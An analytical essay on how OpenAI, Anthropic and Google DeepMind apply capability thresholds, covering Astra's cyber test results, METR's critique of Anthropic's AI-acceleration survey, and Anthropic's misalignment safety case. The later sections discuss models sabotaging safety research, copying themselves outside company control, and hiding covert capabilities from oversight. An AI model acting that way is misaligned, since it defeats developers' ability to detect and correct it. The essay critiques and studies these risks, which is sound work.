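OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. The company wrote in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who shared this uncertainty but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the extra safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the security organisation NTI praised the decision as an example of precaution for other developers.

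*ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post from the same month, pointed out that the new model performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. Perhaps o3 should have had the same precaution, or perhaps OpenAI was worried about something in the agent that the tests did not capture. The post also criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the High security controls that its framework requires, and added that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

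The comparison with o3 makes OpenAI's release of gpt-oss a few weeks later harder to defend. OpenAI had ruled out High for gpt-oss partly because even a version retrained to be dangerous did no better overall than o3. If ChatGPT agent was also about level with o3, OpenAI seems to have demanded much stronger proof of danger for gpt-oss than for the agent. Its more thorough study of gpt-oss partly justifies the difference. But OpenAI had more reason to be cautious with gpt-oss, because a company cannot withdraw weights once people have downloaded them.

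When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI repeated its wording about definitive evidence almost exactly. More than a year later, it still treated Astra as High in biology only "precautionarily". Astra scored above OpenAI's line on three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be saturated. Excluding them leaves one test above the line and one below. Astra exceeded the 80% line on one of the possibly saturated tests only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating a model. It scored 90% with this adjustment and 63% without it.

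The precautionary label therefore protects the public, but after 14 months outsiders know only that OpenAI applies High safeguards. They can't tell from the label whether its models could really help a novice make a weapon. Once the safeguards are running, the company has little incentive to find out, because a finding that they could would be uncomfortable to publish, and showing that they couldn't would probably require slow and expensive laboratory trials. OpenAI does say that more such trials could change its conclusion.

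OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. This was apparently the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI extended that model's safeguards to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 in March. OpenAI's two main tests for High cyber capability were saturated by the time it assessed Astra, and OpenAI retired them.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level for help with cyberattacks. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the Critical Capability Level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This kind of early warning commits a company to less than a High classification does, but it gives outsiders a better idea of where the company thinks the model stands.

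### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI went beyond precaution with Astra. After a few days of internal tests in early August 2026, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's best evidence came from long sessions on real software. Its security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts realised that their copy lacked some of the official version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

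The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, with more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

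A browser and an operating system are not obviously the "many" systems that OpenAI's threshold requires. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and waited for more evidence. OpenAI accepted the label and its burdens, which is evidence against the suspicion that companies always interpret their thresholds in their own favour.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published evidence on the other way a model can qualify as Critical, which is to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that it reviewed the network's design for security and did not plant any way to break in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*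 (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute sees the results as a sign of rapid progress since April, when it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still strong evidence that the Astra models can get through a fairly secure network on their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre evidently took the result seriously,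 as it urged organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). But the result came three months after Astra's release, too late to inform OpenAI's decision.

### When the next level is expensive

Anthropic could easily take precautions with Opus 4 because it already had the ASL-3 safeguards nearly ready. A false alarm at the Critical level is much more expensive and disruptive. In its August statement on pacing, OpenAI wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing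 cost of running the models it covered.

OpenAI also takes a precautionary approach to alarms. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a pause is much less disruptive than halting the development of a model, so it is much easier to promise.

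OpenAI's precaution was less complete for the model as a whole. With ChatGPT agent, uncertainty had been enough for OpenAI to apply the High safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that uncertainty about Astra led the company to slow development and pause only the internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. That may have satisfied the framework, but it was milder than treating Astra as fully Critical from the first day and stopping all development until suitable safeguards were in place.

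When Anthropic released Opus 4, it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but it ruled out the need for ASL-4 on fairly thin evidence. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model for two days and judged it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tests. It also scored about the same as its predecessor on a set of creative biology questions, but Anthropic treated this only as weak evidence, because comparing each model with the last can miss a threshold that is crossed gradually. The evidence mostly pointed the same way, so the conclusion was reasonable, but Anthropic could tolerate less doubt than it could about ASL-3 because it had no ASL-4 safeguards ready to apply.

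Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company's May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, even though Opus 4 was now under ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke the policy then in force, but it is less convincing as an answer to the underlying worry. Outsiders cannot check a company's claim that a model does not need the next level if the company has not publicly defined that level.

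OpenAI had to make a similar judgment about whether Astra was Critical in biology. It used four tests of biological design, and Astra scored below the cutoff on all four. On a test of predicting how well newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, its best score was 0.45 against a cutoff of 0.75. It came much closer on a test about whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI called the cutoffs preliminary and said three had been difficult to set. It based those three partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

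A version of Astra without refusals gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical. OpenAI still concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology, because its scores fell below a set of provisional cutoffs. At the High level, by contrast, OpenAI had added safeguards because it had doubts about the tests. If OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical, it would have had to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards for biology.

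## Has AI begun to speed up AI research? Anthropic's threshold

The biological and cyber thresholds are about what outsiders could do with a model. Anthropic also has a threshold for what its models do inside the company, where they help build their successors. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities of every kind arrive before anyone has tests or safeguards for them. Most of the evidence is inside Anthropic, and its own staff often judge it.

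In February 2026 Anthropic ruled out having met one version of this threshold, and in November it declared that it had met another. Its reasoning is unusually well documented in public, partly because METR reviewed it along the way.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, a model would cross the company's threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working there remotely. Anthropic had built tests for this that required a model to speed up machine-learning code or train small models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of them. In one test, the model made code run 427 times faster, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. It did so with an experimental scaffold, and achieved less than half that speedup with the standard one.

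Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their own field within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Five of the 16 people had given an answer that pointed towards the threshold. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

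Checking was reasonable because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their first, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Staff also said that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. But some of them thought it had enough raw capability for the job and was held back mainly by its tools. It had sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in under a day with a little human guidance.

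Anthropic compromised in choosing whom to survey. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one included staff from infrastructure and general research, who were more representative but may have known the model less well. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their output, although people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

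Anthropic had not set in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected only that a model past the threshold would get "many", across most or all fields. It could therefore have published the original five positive answers, argued that five was not many, and reached the same conclusion, which would have given readers more information than a count of zero.

Anthropic called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that it expected, with high probability, that models in the near future could cross the threshold. A model over the threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had that security, and Anthropic wrote the case anyway, so a mistaken conclusion would have mattered less than one might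 fear.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in its February Risk Report, as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR published two versions of a review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support the claim.

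The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would all choose it, and so would fifteen people who each put the chance at 1%. In both cases, Anthropic would report that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

If a miss would do 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, then under the precautionary rule set out earlier, the company should adopt stricter safeguards once the chance exceeds about 9%. It should therefore adopt them based on the first group's beliefs but not the second's, even though both groups would give identical survey answers.

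METR also thought the survey's wording favoured a rule-out. The title included ASL-4, the stricter level at stake, and staff read in the opening that their answers would be a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording a minor issue, which seems fair, since nobody knows how many answers it changed.

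It gave the same rating to the follow-ups. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five. But checking only the answers that imply high risk can bias a result even if every conversation is neutral. For example, three people might tick "likely" by mistake and two others might tick "unlikely" by mistake. If the company contacts only those who ticked "likely", it corrects the first three errors but misses the other two, and so reports zero "likely" answers when the true number is two.

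One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in its review of the original report. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not say.

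Fifteen answers is also a small number. The respondents were not a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, but even if they had been, fifteen negative answers would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 18% of researchers believing that the threshold had been met. The same calculation gives the upper bound on a model's success rate when it fails every trial of a test.

A more basic difficulty is that staff had to forecast what capabilities three months of work on scaffolding might elicit from a model that some of them had barely used. METR was especially sceptical that people are calibrated about this. The 427-fold result shows why, since a new scaffold had just doubled the model's performance on a task that Anthropic's own engineers had designed.

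METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's published evidence. The people who approved the release in February seem to have been right, but their grounds were too weak to show it, and the evidence from public use did not yet exist.

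METR suggested changes to the survey that would take little effort. Anthropic could let people enter any percentage, or at least add an option such as "<1%", use neutral wording, survey more staff, and report how long each of them had used the model. METR also wanted evidence that would give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency (how much computation it takes to reach a given level of ability).

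Its last objection, that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, would hold even if the survey had been flawless. If AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously, though AI could still not replace any researcher.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's new policy, which took effect later in February, covered AI that could "dramatically accelerate" research as well as AI that could automate it. The company revised the details in April and again in July. Under the July version, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which is far more demanding than replacing one junior researcher. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress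 doubles, and this second condition later became the relevant one.

For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall are improving at double the normal rate. It compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration if it continued.

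The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in effective computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the total would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

If computing power in this example still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling the overall pace through better research alone would therefore require AI to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. This explains how the median respondent in February could report doubled output without Anthropic's progress having doubled.

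In July, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the trend in capabilities is unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect that. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could account for half the pace of progress while the company truthfully reports that the threshold is unmet.

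Several words in the rule need interpreting. "Expect" has no time limit, so a company that expected a doubling in three months and one that expected it in three years could both say the condition held. The rule sets a high standard for the size of the speed-up, which must be a doubling, but a low one for its cause, which need only be "plausible".

Declaring the threshold met would also commit Anthropic to less than it once did. Under the policy in force when Opus 4.6 came out, a model that caused dramatic acceleration would have required security capable of stopping theft by state-level attackers. The July policy lists comparable security among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development, and Risk Reports with outside review.

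### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. By then it had many signs that AI was changing its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of the year, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

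AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up a whole research project. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, while the rest of the work, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, goes no faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. If coding takes up only 30% of the time, the speed-up is about 1.4.

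In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was "less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The private version, which METR read, put the speed-up closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from this version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

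METR was right about that. Suppose, for illustration, that the central estimate was 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 43%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower this chance somewhat, but not to a level that most readers would associate with "not yet". The public wording accurately reported the best guess but was misleading about how close it was to the threshold.

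It also addressed only half of the rule, because "not yet" describes what Anthropic had observed, and the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects. The estimate was just below the threshold and models were still improving, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have been confident that no doubling was coming.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

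### METR's estimate of about two

On the same day, METR released its own estimate, based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

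The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. In its standard form, a model of ability *θ* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *b*, where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting this formula to all the results at once places models and benchmarks on a common scale, even if no model has been run on every benchmark.

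To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to scores over time in an earlier period and another in a later period, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the ratio is 1.9.

METR found that ratio for the period since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the related figures. The right-hand column below converts each of them into the terms of the policy's example, assuming that points on the index rise linearly with the logarithm of effective computing power.

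| Estimate | Rate compared with the past | Yearly gain if 9-fold was normal |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main result on the index | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 81-fold |
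| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 17-fold to 729-fold |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures as low as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons why including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is presumably an artefact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

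The later slope is also harder to measure. It is based on about a year of recent models, which have saturated many benchmarks, so their positions on the scale depend on the few benchmarks that are still difficult.

It is also hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. If models normally gain 10 points a year and one breakthrough adds another 5, that year's gain of 15 looks like an acceleration of 1.5, but the next year they go back to gaining 10. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, since they continue along the steeper line. One of them, called Model 2, appeared in August to be stronger than anything Anthropic sold, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,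 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Outsiders who can see only released models would have reached a different answer.

METR's staff evidently did not all agree. Brinsa reports that most of those who worked on the assessment put the pace at about double. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the work as her colleagues', went further than METR's formal review. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the dramatic acceleration threshold "has already been crossed".

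### How much of it is due to AI

A doubling counts under the policy only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave reasons for not attributing the acceleration it saw to AI, according to the notes *Autonomy Threat Models*. By November, METR thought that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it was very unsure of the figure. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

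The 80% figure makes it unclear whether doubling the pace of progress would meet the threshold. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2. The new pace is only 1.67 times that. Anthropic's policy seems to require a pace at least double both the old pace and the pace without AI, so on a strict reading the new pace would need to be 2.4. On a looser reading, a pace of 2 is enough, because the condition that AI be a substantial cause already deals with the other factors.

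Cotra and a strict reader could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The looser reading is probably closer to what Anthropic intended, because the strict one would make the separate condition about causes nearly redundant. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice to make it clearer, but it still allows both readings.

METR's figures also come mostly from tasks with clear right answers. Research depends as well on choosing good problems and noticing when a result is wrong, and Anthropic's staff saw both among Opus 4.6's weaknesses. The threshold refers to "AI aggregate capabilities", so someone has to judge whether an index built from well-specified tasks is a good enough proxy. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is directly relevant to what Anthropic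 should expect.

### Declaring the threshold met

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

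The published estimates had hardly changed. In August, Anthropic's private figure was just below 2, and it reported that the threshold was unmet. In November, METR's index was 1.9 and METR's overall judgment was about 2, and Anthropic reported that the threshold was met. Anthropic's conclusion changed mostly because it applied the "expect" half of "observe or expect", which had been in the policy since at least July. Anthropic may also have had new evidence about models in training, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

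The rule plainly allows Anthropic to rely on expectation, and doing so was the more cautious choice, because a warning that comes only after progress has doubled would leave little time to prepare. Relying on expectation also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without saying that its August report had been wrong about current models. The drawback is that an expectation is even harder to check than an observation. METR could recalculate an indicator from Anthropic's data and get 1.97, but no comparable calculation would show whether Anthropic really expected in July that progress would double, or how soon.

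### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked at the same question in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up in its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, by the news site Decrypt, reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

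AI may have begun to speed up research at one company before the other. But the two companies also use different indexes and baselines, and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed that company's data. A real difference of that size would be hard to distinguish from a difference in method. Google DeepMind attributed its above-trend model to computing power, whereas METR examined that explanation for Anthropic and rejected it. No outside body has published a comparable study of Google DeepMind, so its finding has had less scrutiny.

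Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict it within weeks. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The company may have changed its mind, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more loosely than its analysts would. But both statements could also be true if other sources of progress were slowing down, because AI could then be contributing a great deal while the index rose no faster than before. Anthropic considered this case in July, and under its rule Google DeepMind would not have crossed the threshold.

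## Judging whether safeguards suffice and the remaining risk is acceptable

When a model crosses a capability threshold, or a company treats it as if it had, the company must judge how well its safeguards work, how much harm could still follow, and whether the model's benefits justify that harm. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risks are under control, but neither phrase is tied to a probability. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

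Safeguard tests have the same weakness as capability tests. If testers fail to get past a filter, better testers might still succeed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). A company that relied only on its own testers could easily overrate its filters.

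Besides knowing how strong the filters are, the company has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed if they got past the filters, and how much damage they would do. No test of the model supplies those figures, so the company needs an argument that connects its measurements to its guesses.

### How OpenAI accepts a risk

OpenAI described its procedure in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The document covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in the company's Preparedness Framework.

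OpenAI first works out which risk tier a model has reached in each area, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. It then considers the scale and probability of the harm that could remain after safeguards, allowing for safety margins. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. If the risk is within those levels, OpenAI may approve the model, but it has to document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Its Safety Advisory Group advises on this, as do outside experts "as available and appropriate".

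The procedure is partly circular, because OpenAI doesn't define what level of risk is acceptable or when risk has been sufficiently minimized. Its one example of a safety margin is precautionary classification, which allows for uncertainty about what a model can do but not about how much harm would get past the safeguards.

The duty to write down what would undermine the justification is more useful. If OpenAI accepts a risk because its filters cover all traffic, for example, somebody can check later whether they still do. OpenAI also promises to update its report on any model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk.

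### How confidence passes through a safety case

A written justification of this kind is a simple safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe", and keeps splitting it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

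Confidence in the conclusion depends on how the claims supporting it combine. If the conclusion needs four independent claims to be true and each is 90% certain, the conclusion is only about 66% certain (0.9⁴). Backup safeguards can raise confidence. If two independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time. But if the same mistake would defeat both, the second adds almost no protection.

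Anthropic has tried this method on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's models that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report contains a longer, more formal version of the argument.

### Anthropic's misalignment argument

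The argument concerns a model that has wide access inside an organisation and uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment into three kinds. Anthropic calls it "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that testing ought to reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

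expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that Anthropic fails to prevent

It then adds up the results. The table shows the grade that Anthropic gives each factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | How much harm would it do? | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | "low" | "likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "very unlikely" | No grade | "somewhat likely" |
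| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate grade | "low", counting the chance that it occurs | "likely" |

The formula shows where the argument is most vulnerable, even though Mowshowitz is right that it is an accounting identity, true by definition but with terms nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent the harm from pervasive misalignment, which is the worst case. The argument that this risk is low therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist.

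Anthropic supports that claim with four weaker ones. It considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its tests of the current models' alignment. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave and, separately, given the details of how it trained the current models.

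Four such claims can together support "very unlikely", but only if they are fairly independent. Suppose each "unlikely" would, on its own, move a neutral person from 50% to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" from 50% to 30%. Those are odds of 1 to 4 and 3 to 7. If the claims are independent, their odds multiply, so the four together give (1/4)² × (3/7)², or about 0.011, a probability of roughly 1%. If the four depend on the same assumption and that assumption is wrong, the probability could be 20% or more.

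They do share the assumption that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them. This is Anthropic's first claim, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. METR warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol that a deceptive model could also have a clean record.

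Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first claim is false, and that the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the case where the claim is false. More evidence of good behaviour would barely reduce this part of the risk.

For most of the pathways, Anthropic's argument that it would prevent harm has four steps: a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, many of them would happen where the company is watching, the company would detect at least one, and it would then stop the harm. Anthropic rates the conclusion "likely". If the four steps were independent and each was 80% certain, the conclusion would be only 41% certain. Each step would need to be about 95% certain for the conclusion to reach 81%. Anthropic may well be that confident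 in each step, but its wording does not make this clear.

Mowshowitz also disputes the "somewhat likely" in the pervasive case. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic does not know about it, the company's tests have already failed badly, so the company is unlikely to stop the harm. This seems right, because Anthropic has to estimate the third factor for a world in which it was wrong about the first, and it should be much less confident in its monitoring in that world.

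An argument of this kind can also fail to account for some risks. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* praises an earlier Anthropic report on its Mythos model for analysing whether misalignment could spread while a model is in use. But none of the Anthropic report's later sections, including the overall assessment, referred to that analysis. In August, Anthropic argued that its eight pathways were sufficient. Mowshowitz replied that a company has already thought about how to handle the dangers on its list, so its success with those is poor evidence about dangers it has not thought of.

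METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, much as it had in its May review of Anthropic's staff survey.

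### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic graded this risk "very low" in February and raised the grade to "low" in August. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic also said that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and presented the change as an allowance for greater uncertainty.

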